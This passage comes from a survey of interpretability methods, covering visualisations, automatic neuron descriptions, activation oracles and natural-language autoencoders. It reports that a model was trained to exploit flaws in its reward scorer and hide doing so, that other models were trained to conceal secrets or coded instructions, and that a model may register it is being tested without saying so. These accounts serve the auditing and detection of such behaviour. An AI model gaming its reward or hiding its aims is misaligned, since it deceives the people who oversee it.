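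Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered whether the harder test was unfair. It would be if the images that activate a unit most strongly formed a separate group, because people would then be learning about one behaviour and answering questions about another. They found that the activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars at every level of activation could produce the same pattern.

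High activation may also be the wrong basis for choosing exemplars. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out that a unit can be very active on an image without contributing much to the network's answer. Their method starts from an output, such as "dog", and works backwards through the layers, dividing the credit for that output among the units. It then selects the images for which a given unit received the most credit. A unit can therefore have one set of exemplars for "dog" and another for a different output.

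The researchers applied their method to a photograph that a network had classified as a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. A map of the important pixels mainly highlighted the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe. But when they divided credit for the classification among units, the largest share went to a dotted texture, which they located on the bird's body. Exemplars chosen for credit are more useful for understanding why the network gave an answer, though exemplars chosen for activation are still the obvious choice for predicting when a unit will be active.

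### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The experiments above tested single units of image classifiers, which may partly explain their poor results, since a feature can correspond to a combination of units. More recent work tests features from sparse autoencoders and larger general-purpose vision models.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small test of synthetic images for 100 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at sets of four images without knowing which of three methods had produced them. They described what each set had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The paper's new method, EnergyDPS, received the highest ratings from the people and both AI models.

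This shows progress in making pictures with a clear theme, but the theme may be wrong. Nobody had to predict how active a feature would be on a new photograph. A method could earn high ratings by producing four pictures of bicycles for a feature that responds to any thin metal bars, so these ratings don't overturn the earlier results.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) studies vision foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use, and measures two kinds of understanding separately. The first is knowing where in an image a feature is active, which people show by clicking on a spot. The score is

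0.5 · p/m if p < m

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

where p is the activation at that spot on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is the feature's mean activation. If m is 0.2, a click where the activation is 0.6 scores 0.75, and a click where it is 0.1 scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 means the same thing for a feature that is active in one small spot as for one that is active across most of the image.

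The second is knowing what the feature is. People write a short description of it and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. The researchers check whether people's descriptions agree, and use a model that compares text with pictures to check whether each description fits nine images. Low agreement with low confidence suggests that the feature is ambiguous, while a confident description that fits the images badly suggests that the person misread the feature.

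The paper concludes, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did, that a more capable model is not necessarily easier to interpret. Its separation of "where" from "what" is useful for finding representations without words. If people reliably click in the right places but can't agree on a description, the feature is a good candidate for something people can see but can't easily name.

Such tests are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic measures. They first tried measuring how concentrated a unit's activity was within an image and how rarely the unit was active, but neither usefully predicted how well people would do.

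*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead compares the exemplars by meaning. Its software turns each exemplar into a point in a space that represents what the image is about. A "clarity" score measures how easy it is to see a common theme, and a "polysemanticity" score measures whether the exemplars have several distinct themes. Studies with people tested how well these scores match human judgement. A possible weakness is that the scores depend on the model that supplies the space. If that model does not capture a subtle pattern, a set of pictures that an expert would understand immediately may get a low clarity score.

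### Do the pictures show something with no human equivalent?

Perhaps people do badly in these experiments because some units represent nothing that a person could grasp. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, argues that the internal states of a network are "non-concepts", which have no intuitive equivalent in the real world. People can represent a non-concept only in terms of what it is not. He compares non-concepts to points in a word embedding, which represents words as positions in a space. The best answer to a question may lie between words, but the system can only return the nearest ones. Offert thinks a regulariser has a similar effect on synthetic images, because it expresses an unfamiliar pattern in terms of natural photographs.

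Offert's main example is a network that Yahoo built to detect pornography. Gabriel Goh generated the images that the network scored as least pornographic and got hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Offert objects that "not pornographic" has no positive content of this kind, and suspects that the scenery came from the negative examples Yahoo used in training. But if he is right, the pictures were informative, because they showed that the network had an association with countryside that the label "safe for work" would have hidden. Alternatively, the image generator may have supplied some of the scenery, which would support his complaint about regularisers.

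That complaint justifies distrusting a single synthetic image. It applies less to exemplars, which need no regulariser, or to the plots for the curve units, which came from plain drawings. The comparison with words is less convincing, because it treats having no word as having no concept. In Zettersten and Lupyan's experiments, people could learn categories defined by colours with no agreed name, though they found it harder.

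Offert also cites evidence that random combinations of units produce pictures as meaningful as those of single units, which might suggest that people can find a theme in anything. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions in activation space often look interpretable, but less often than single units. If people were inventing the themes, there would be no reason for single units to look interpretable more often.

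Some units still make no sense to anyone. Borowski and colleagues found that the difficult ones tended to have varied exemplars, or to respond to something that matched no human concept they could identify. Such a unit might represent a non-concept, or it might mix several ordinary concepts. A sparse autoencoder could help distinguish these cases. If it splits the unit's activity into features that people can recognise, the unit was a mixture. If it doesn't, that would be some evidence for Offert's view, though the autoencoder may just have divided the activity badly.

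Offert advises using many images instead of one. The experiments support this, since people did better with nine reference pictures than with one.

### Can a synthetic image be wrong about its unit?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a synthetic image can be unrelated to what a unit normally does. The researchers altered networks so that units behaved almost as before on photographs, but the standard method for synthesizing images produced pictures of something else. A unit that responds to feathers could yield a picture of a doughnut, and the researchers also made the method produce the Mona Lisa. In one network, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use such changes to deceive an outside auditor who relied on synthetic images.

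Most networks have had no such tampering, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They used the units of its last layer, because each of those corresponds to a known category. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured the similarity of the activations in each layer and scaled it as follows:

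s = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Each r is a rank correlation, which is high when two images activate a layer's units in a similar order of strength. r_same compares photographs from one category, r_different compares photographs from different categories, and r_synthetic compares a category's photographs with its synthetic images. When s is 0, the layer's activations for a synthetic cat are no more similar to those for a real cat than the activations for an aeroplane are. In the first two thirds of the layers, s was roughly 0, and it rose only in the last third.

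A cartoon cat also differs from a photograph in its edges and textures, and still shows people what the unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in the simplest properties, but they argue that the similarity should appear by the layers that respond to parts of objects. This is a fair objection to treating the synthetic image as an account of how the network recognises cats, but a weaker objection to using it as a guide to what the unit responds to. The test also covered only the last layer, so it doesn't directly count against the curve units, where photographs and drawings support what the synthetic images show.

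Suppose someone knows which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If she guesses the midpoint between those activations for every other image, she will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

Two units can have the same pictures of what activates them most and least, yet respond differently to other images. Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness a and b, from 0 for black to 1 for white. One unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

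The proof is about guarantees, so it is consistent with people doing well on many real units, as they did in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. But it means that better-looking pictures of what activates a unit most can't remove the uncertainty about its weaker responses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always combining the images with other evidence such as exemplars. They add that exemplars can also mislead, since other researchers have found ways to manipulate them.

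One more measurement, with a single pixel white, would be enough to tell the two-pixel units apart. The tuning curves for the curve units similarly record the response at many orientations instead of only at the peak. The researchers could measure these curves because they already knew that orientation was worth varying, and pictures are a good way to get that first idea.

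## What does a long description capture that a word or phrase misses?

Suppose the photographs that most strongly activate a unit are all close-ups of animals' eyes. The label "eye" fits every one, but so does "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight". *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) gives that phrase as an example of the detail wanted from an automatic description. Someone who has read the phrase would expect the unit to respond to a wet olive but not to a closed eye, the opposite of what they would expect from "eye" alone.

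A long description can also include what lowers a unit's activation and what doesn't affect it, such as the colour of the background. But each added detail may be false, and the models that write these descriptions often make details up.

### From word lists to experiments

Early automatic methods chose a unit's label from a fixed list. Network Dissection (2017) compared a unit's activity with concepts that people had already marked in a collection of images. The list was bound to leave things out. Olah and colleagues, for instance, found that some units of InceptionV1 respond to a change from fine to coarse detail, which the list might not have included.

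MILAN could write new phrases because it had learned from descriptions written by people. CLIP-Dissect used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, so researchers no longer needed people to annotate images for this purpose. In later systems such as MAIA, a language model proposes a description, finds or generates images to test it, measures the unit's activation on them and revises the description. Such a system could test the unit on an image of the wet olive, which might never appear among the unit's top photographs.

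### Scoring a description

To score a description, a researcher gives it to a person or a language model, asks for a predicted activation on each of several new inputs, and compares the predictions p with the measured activations a. One common score is their correlation:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

where p̄ and ā are the averages. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

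A unit might respond to red umbrellas but not to umbrellas of other colors. Suppose its activation is 8 on each of two photographs of red umbrellas, 0 on a photograph of a blue umbrella and 0 on one of a chair. A reader given the label "umbrellas" predicts 8, 8, 8 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.58 with the actual activations. A reader given "red umbrellas" predicts all four correctly, for a correlation of 1. But if the researcher had used a second chair instead of the blue umbrella, both readers would have scored 1. The extra detail therefore improves the score only if the test includes hard negatives, which are images like the blue umbrella that fit the shorter label but don't activate the unit.

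A researcher can also generate new inputs from the description and measure whether they activate the unit. This can show that a description is wrong, but not that it is too narrow. If a unit responds to anything red, pictures of red umbrellas will activate it strongly, and "red umbrellas" will pass the test.

### Describing a monkey's neurons

Lad and colleagues generated images from their descriptions in this way. They described neurons in macaque brains and tested the descriptions on deep networks that model those neurons.

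The networks, which the researchers call digital twins, learned from recordings of monkeys looking at natural images to predict each neuron's response. Lad and colleagues kept only the neurons that the networks predicted reasonably well. These were 438 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a middle stage of visual processing. The results therefore leave out 48% of the recorded V4 neurons.

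For each neuron, the digital twin predicted the response to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, and the researchers took the 15 with the highest predictions and the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that handles both text and images, described each photograph in a paragraph detailed enough for someone to redraw it. To check the descriptions, the researchers had an image generator, Imagen 4.0, redraw a sample of the photographs from them. The results resembled the originals much more than they resembled unrelated photographs.

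Gemini then compared the captions to find what each set of 15 had in common. The researchers gave it captions instead of photographs because models of this kind are poor at finding a simple visual property, such as an angle, that many pictures share. Gemini wrote a short account of what activates the neuron and another of what suppresses it. It also noted which properties could vary freely, and the typical size, position and colour of the important features. For neurons that are nearly silent most of the time, a low response reveals little, so the researchers used only the activating images.

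The researchers tested each account by having a language model turn it into several prompts. Imagen generated pictures from the prompts, and the digital twin predicted the neuron's response to each picture. A program also searched for the rotation, size and position of each picture that gave the most extreme response. The researchers ran the same search on random photographs for comparison. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best picture produced a response within the most extreme 5% or 1% of responses to natural images.

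| Area | Purpose of the pictures | Threshold | From descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Activate | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Activate | Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Suppress | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4 | Suppress | Bottom 1% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Activate | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Activate | Top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Suppress | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
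| V1 | Suppress | Bottom 1% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The activating descriptions worked as well in V1 as in V4, even though V1 neurons respond mainly to edges at particular angles, which are hard to specify in words. The search over rotations could find the right angle even if the description left it out, and Lad and colleagues say that the descriptions often did not specify orientation, size and position. Random photographs went through the same search, but few of them consist mainly of bold edges. A stricter comparison would have used a description of a different neuron in the same area.

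Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron failed for over 40% of the V1 neurons tested. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different kinds of image may suppress a V1 neuron, so one description covers only some of them. They also suggest that image generators may draw angles and fine detail too imprecisely. This second explanation is less convincing because, by their own account, such errors should do more harm to pictures meant to activate a neuron, which have a narrower target, and those pictures did well.

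No monkey saw any of the generated pictures. Lad and colleagues expect the predictions to hold up because recordings from animals have supported similar digital twins, but they call an experiment with animals an essential next step. They also warn that all the models in the process were trained on images much like ImageNet's, so the models may match one another more closely than they would match a brain.

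The experiment also did not compare paragraphs with short labels. It shows that a paragraph contains enough information to drive most of these modelled neurons to an extreme, but a word might have been enough for some of them. The word "eye", for example, might have produced pictures that activated the eye-like neurons just as strongly.

### What text loses and pictures restore

Neurons with similar preferences ought to have similar descriptions. To test this, Lad and colleagues compared the images that most activate each neuron, for every pair of neurons in an area. They measured similarity separately using the neural activity that the images evoke, a vision model's representation of the images, and a language model's representation of the captions or the finished descriptions. They then correlated these sets of similarities.

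In V4, the similarities based on neural activity correlated at 0.52 with those based on the images, but at only 0.36 with those based on the descriptions. When the researchers turned the descriptions into pictures and gave those to the vision model, the correlation rose to 0.43. In V1, the correlations were 0.62 for the original images, 0.23 for the descriptions and 0.34 for the pictures made from them. Turning the text back into pictures therefore recovered only part of the lost correlation.

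A picture generated from a description can match the neurons better than the description itself, probably because the image generator adds what it has learned about how things look. If a description mentions a snail's shell, the generator adds the spiral and the sheen. A reader who has seen such shells can imagine these details too, so a description can convey more visual detail than it states. Part of the gap may also come from the language model used in the comparison, which compares texts by meaning and may miss similarities in appearance.

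### Reading the activations of a language model

A description of a unit covers how it responds to many inputs. Some methods for language models instead describe the information in a whole list of activations at one point in one text. The model has a separate list for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer.

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a family of methods for copying activations from one prompt to another. A researcher runs a model M on a source prompt S and copies the activations at position i in layer l. She then runs a model M*, which can be M itself, on a target prompt T and inserts the copy at position i* in layer l*. If T is a request to explain whatever is at that position, M*'s continuation serves as a description.

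A model that has never had to explain inserted activations is not very good at it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do it. An activation oracle receives activations from a target model together with a question in ordinary language, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The prompt contains a placeholder for each list of activations v, and the researchers add v to the oracle's own activations h at that placeholder:

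h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

‖·‖ means the length of a list treated as an arrow. If h has length 10 and v has length 300, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. This gives activations from different sources a similar influence.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions given to the target model, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

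Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on information that never appears in the target's input. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, a model had learned to follow coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. For each test, the researchers wrote two questions, chose the better one using separate prompts, and reported its results.

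High accuracy is hard to interpret if the input contains the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by training target models on facts about 100 fictional people. They then gave a target model only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as that person's favourite food. Untrained models answered correctly about 5% of the time, compared with about 14% for oracles for three openly available models and 35% for one for Claude Haiku 3.5.

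Those scores are low, but the facts may not have been clearly present in the activations. The target models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

More seriously, an oracle usually answers even when it has little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues note that it often guesses wrongly and has not been trained to express uncertainty. It can also base a guess on the wording of the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change accuracy by 10 percentage points. In one case, they asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, and the oracle replied with a story about making a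 brand name memorable.

### Rebuilding activations from a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method does not need a question. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives a list of activations h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild h. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the information has to pass through text instead of a list of features. Training makes the average value of this error as small as possible:

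‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it writes several descriptions, receives a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions, and becomes more likely to write similar ones.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

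FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activations)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

At first, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so the researchers started by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. Training on these summaries gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models they studied.

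The two models could have developed a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was probably using the meaning of the sentences rather than their exact wording.

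An NLA helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as though the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples. An activation oracle needs a question, and it would have been hard to think of the right one in this case.

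They also used NLAs to change what a model wrote. When Opus 4.6 was writing the second line of a couplet, its NLA description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time.

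That edit might simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse", but another experiment makes this explanation less plausible. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earn a penalty instead of a reward. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't name any number. However, its behaviour in this test was fragile and apparently did not recur with the public version of the model.

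An auditing test provides the clearest example of a description conveying more than a label. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed supposed flaws in the program that scores an AI model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit those flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated why the model behaved this way. Sparse autoencoder features revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate, while NLA descriptions connected a habit to known flaws in the scoring program. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data.

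This success has another possible explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the altered model, so the verbalizer had been trained on the same documents. Its mention of the study may have come from that training instead of from the activations. They acknowledge that a verbalizer could in general describe things the activations do not contain.

### Fluent descriptions that are false

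NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description wrongly said that the text referred to a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about names, quotations or other details. Statements that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

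Training does not reliably remove false details, because some of them help with reconstruction. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, reconstruction worsened most when the deleted statement was true. But deleting a false statement related to the passage did more harm than deleting an irrelevant one. The name of the wrong chronicle may still help the reconstructor produce activations typical of Korean history, even though it misinforms a human reader.

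*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects the reconstruction score for how similar activations are to one another in general:

r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, cos measures its similarity to the real activations h, and "floor" is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. If the floor is 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 gives a corrected score of 0.75. The corrected score is a fairer measure of reconstruction, but a false description that leads to the right activations will still score well.

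*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that descriptions can allow good reconstruction without being true. The experiment replaced the plausible summaries in the first stage of training with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reconstruction only required the statements to vary consistently with the activations. If descriptions of recipes always mentioned volcanoes, for example, the reconstructor could learn to associate volcanoes with recipes. Translating the descriptions into French would not reveal the problem, because the translations would mention volcanoes too.

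*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a subtler kind of error by measuring how often a model, given an NLA description, preferred a true account of the activations to a false one. When the false accounts described other activations, the model preferred the true account in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activations with one, two or four claims changed, it did so only 56% to 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. NLA descriptions are therefore very good at showing which activations they belong to, which reconstruction rewards, but much worse at showing whether a particular claim about those activations is true, which reconstruction does not reward.

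Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained unsupported details. Both may be right, since they studied different models and measured errors differently. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that results on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued. They reduced false claims with changes to the method, such as letting an NLA use activations from several layers and positions.

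Chen proposes a different reward for the verbalizer. A description usually fits a range of possible activations, but the standard reconstructor gives only a single best guess. For example, one description might fit activations whose value is either 4 or 6 with equal probability, while another fits values spread in a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess is 5 and the average squared error is 1 in both cases, so both descriptions get the same standard reward. Chen's Flow-NLA models the whole range, so it can reward the description that correctly narrows down the possibilities. In tests on three families of models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

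### Claims that nobody can check directly

NLAs are interesting for their claims about what the model has concluded but not stated. A researcher can't check these claims by reading the input, as she can with claims about the input itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for instance, wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking a safety test when it didn't say so.

They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those it never openly mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to seem more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried.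 This suggests that the descriptions are related to something relevant, but it doesn't show that any one of them is correct.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is "not fully convinced" that NLAs are a good way to detect this kind of awareness. He raises his doubts briefly in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), in a review of the J-lens, a readout limited to single tokens. The J-lens and NLAs gave similar results on test awareness, which Nanda counts as some support for each, but he expects some agreement anyway because both rely on how the model represents words. He also doesn't trust NLAs enough to be sure of case studies that treat their findings as the right answers.

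Nanda still calls NLAs "decent techniques" and thinks they probably detect something. His caution fits how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means. In the Russian case, the descriptions led the researchers to look for the faulty training examples, which were better evidence than the descriptions.

### When is a description too long?

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each list of activations, so describing a single layer across a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, far more than anyone could read. The writing also gets worse as training continues, because the reward does not depend on good writing.

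Shorter descriptions lose information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut descriptions to two or three sentences, a network became substantially worse at rebuilding the original long list of numbers from them. But a detail that helps the network may be useless to a person. The researchers themselves look for general themes and repeated claims in the descriptions, which amounts to summarizing them.

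It is still unclear how much longer descriptions help people, because in these experiments the descriptions were mostly used by other models. Image generators drew pictures from Lad and colleagues' descriptions, and reconstructors and AI agents used those from NLAs. A paragraph may contain the right conditions and still be too hard for people to apply to a new case, like the phrase that did not help students sort Rosedahl and colleagues' striped discs.

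A researcher could measure what a longer description adds by giving different groups of people a label, a sentence, a paragraph or a page about the same unit, then asking all of them to predict its activation on hard negatives. If the paragraph gave better predictions than the sentence, the extra detail would be worth reading. If the page did no better than the paragraph, or did worse because people lost track of the conditions, it would be too long. If a paragraph is accurate but awkward to use, people might learn a new word for what it describes.

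A description of any length may miss some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put everything in its activations into words. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger that it cannot report but that other methods can detect. They also note that an NLA describes activations at one point and does not show how activations are arranged relative to one another. In the hypothetical tide-forecasting network, an NLA might correctly describe the activations for high water, but a longer description of that hour would not show that the activations for successive hours form a loop.

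## Can a diagram say what a representation means?

What a network represents can depend on how several activations lie relative to one another. Suppose a language model's activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. Labeling each point with its day would be correct but would leave out the circle. The same labels would be correct if the points lay in alphabetical order or were all the same distance apart, so they give no evidence that Sunday lies next to Monday, though a reader who knows the calendar might assume it.

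The circle also makes a calculation possible. Number the days from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6, and put day k at the angle

θ = 2πk/7

so that each day is about 51.4 degrees from the next. Going forward n days means rotating by 2πn/7. Friday is day 4, so three days after Friday is 4 + 3 = 7. That is a full turn, which ends at the same point as 0, or Monday. The end of the week needs no special rule, because going from Sunday to Monday is a rotation like any other.

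Researchers call such a curve a manifold, meaning a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies smoothly. A drawing of the circle works like a map, because distance around it corresponds to the time between two days. But the drawing is accurate only if the network has this arrangement, and it explains the network's behaviour only if the network uses that arrangement.

### What a drawing adds to a formula

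The formula θ = 2πk/7 contains everything in the drawing, and so do seven sentences such as "Saturday comes after Friday". Words can therefore express what the circle shows.

The drawing may still be easier to use. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish informational from computational equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a person can infer the same things from both, and computationally equivalent if those inferences are also about as quick and easy to make from either one. A diagram and a set of sentences can contain the same information but differ greatly in how much work it takes to use them.

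Larkin and Simon attribute much of the difference to search. A diagram puts facts about neighbouring things near each other, whereas in a list a reader may have to hunt for them. Suppose the seven sentences about the week are in random order. To find the day three days after Friday, a reader has to find the sentence about Friday, then the one about Saturday, then the one about Sunday. With the circle, she puts a finger on Friday and moves it three places.

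The "sometimes" in their title matters because a diagram isn't always the easiest way to solve a problem. To find the day 100 days after Friday, it is easier to use arithmetic than to count places around a circle. If Monday is 0, Friday is 4, and dividing 104 by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, which is Sunday.

A formula is also better for testing. McCoy and colleagues write a network's representation of a structure as

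W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ stands for an element, such as a letter, and rᵢ for its position. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. They calculated activations from equations of this form, put them in place of a network's own, and found that its behaviour hardly changed. Nobody could do that with a drawing alone.

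But their example of letter pairs shows why people might want the drawing as well. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA becomes [3, 1], and the nine possible pairs form a square grid. After W and b have changed the numbers, a reader can no longer recognize CA from its entry. On a plot, the nine points still form three rows of three, in a slanted grid.

Research on these arrangements has tested models but not readers. To find out whether a diagram helps, a researcher could give one group of people the labels for a set of activations, a second the formula and a third the drawing. Each group would then predict how the model's answer changes when the researcher moves an activation to a new point.

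### Finding the weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no change of axes turns it into parts that are independent or parts that are never active together. A city's latitude and longitude, for example, might be two separate features if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. On the unit circle, the two coordinates depend on each other because x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values of y.

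A sparse autoencoder tends to break a circle into many features that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped features by direction, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. They found the days and months in Mistral 7B too. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and they did not know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

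To test whether models use the circles, researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then took the activations at the starting day's name and moved their position on the circle to that of a replacement day. They replaced everything else in those activations with its average over all the questions, so that no other trace of the original day could affect the result. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in all the activations from a question about the replacement day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

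This shows that the rest of the model can identify which day it was given from a position on the circle alone. It doesn't show that the model computes the answer by rotating that position. GPT-2 had circles for both days and months, yet it answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get.

### Circles that come from word counts

Circles also appear in systems that can't do arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trained word embeddings on Wikipedia. These models learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other, yet the months still formed a circle.

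Karkada and colleagues prove why. Suppose that how often two months occur together, after allowing for how common each one is, depends only on the time between them. January and March then have the same relationship as June and August. For N words evenly spaced around a cycle, PCA gives word i the coordinates

√(2/N) · [√λ₁ cos(2πi/N), √λ₁ sin(2πi/N), √λ₂ cos(4πi/N), √λ₂ sin(4πi/N), …]

The first two coordinates trace a circle, and later pairs of coordinates go around it two or more times. The λs depend on how quickly the association between words weakens as the time between them grows.

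This formula implies that a perfect-looking circle can be weak evidence. The λs set the size of each pair of coordinates but not its shape. If λ₁ is even slightly larger than the others, a plot of the two strongest directions will show a perfect circle. Seven days give three pairs of coordinates, so if every day were almost equally similar to every other, the circle would account for little more than a third of the variation among the days, and the plot would look the same. A researcher should therefore report how much of the variation her plot includes.

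A sequence with no loop can also produce a curve. Karkada and colleagues derive a separate formula for sequences with two ends, such as historical years. Each coordinate is again a wave, so a plot of any two coordinates is a curve.

These curves are still present in the data, because PCA only chooses an angle from which to view the points and does not bend them. The circle also reflects the calendar. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the circle remained in embeddings of moderate size. They explain that many other words also depend on the time of year. For example, if both December and January often occur near "snow", they will end up close together even if they never share a sentence.

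Researchers can see from a plotted circle that a model has learned the order of the months, but they have to intervene on the circular representation to find out whether the model uses it.

### A model that adds in base ten

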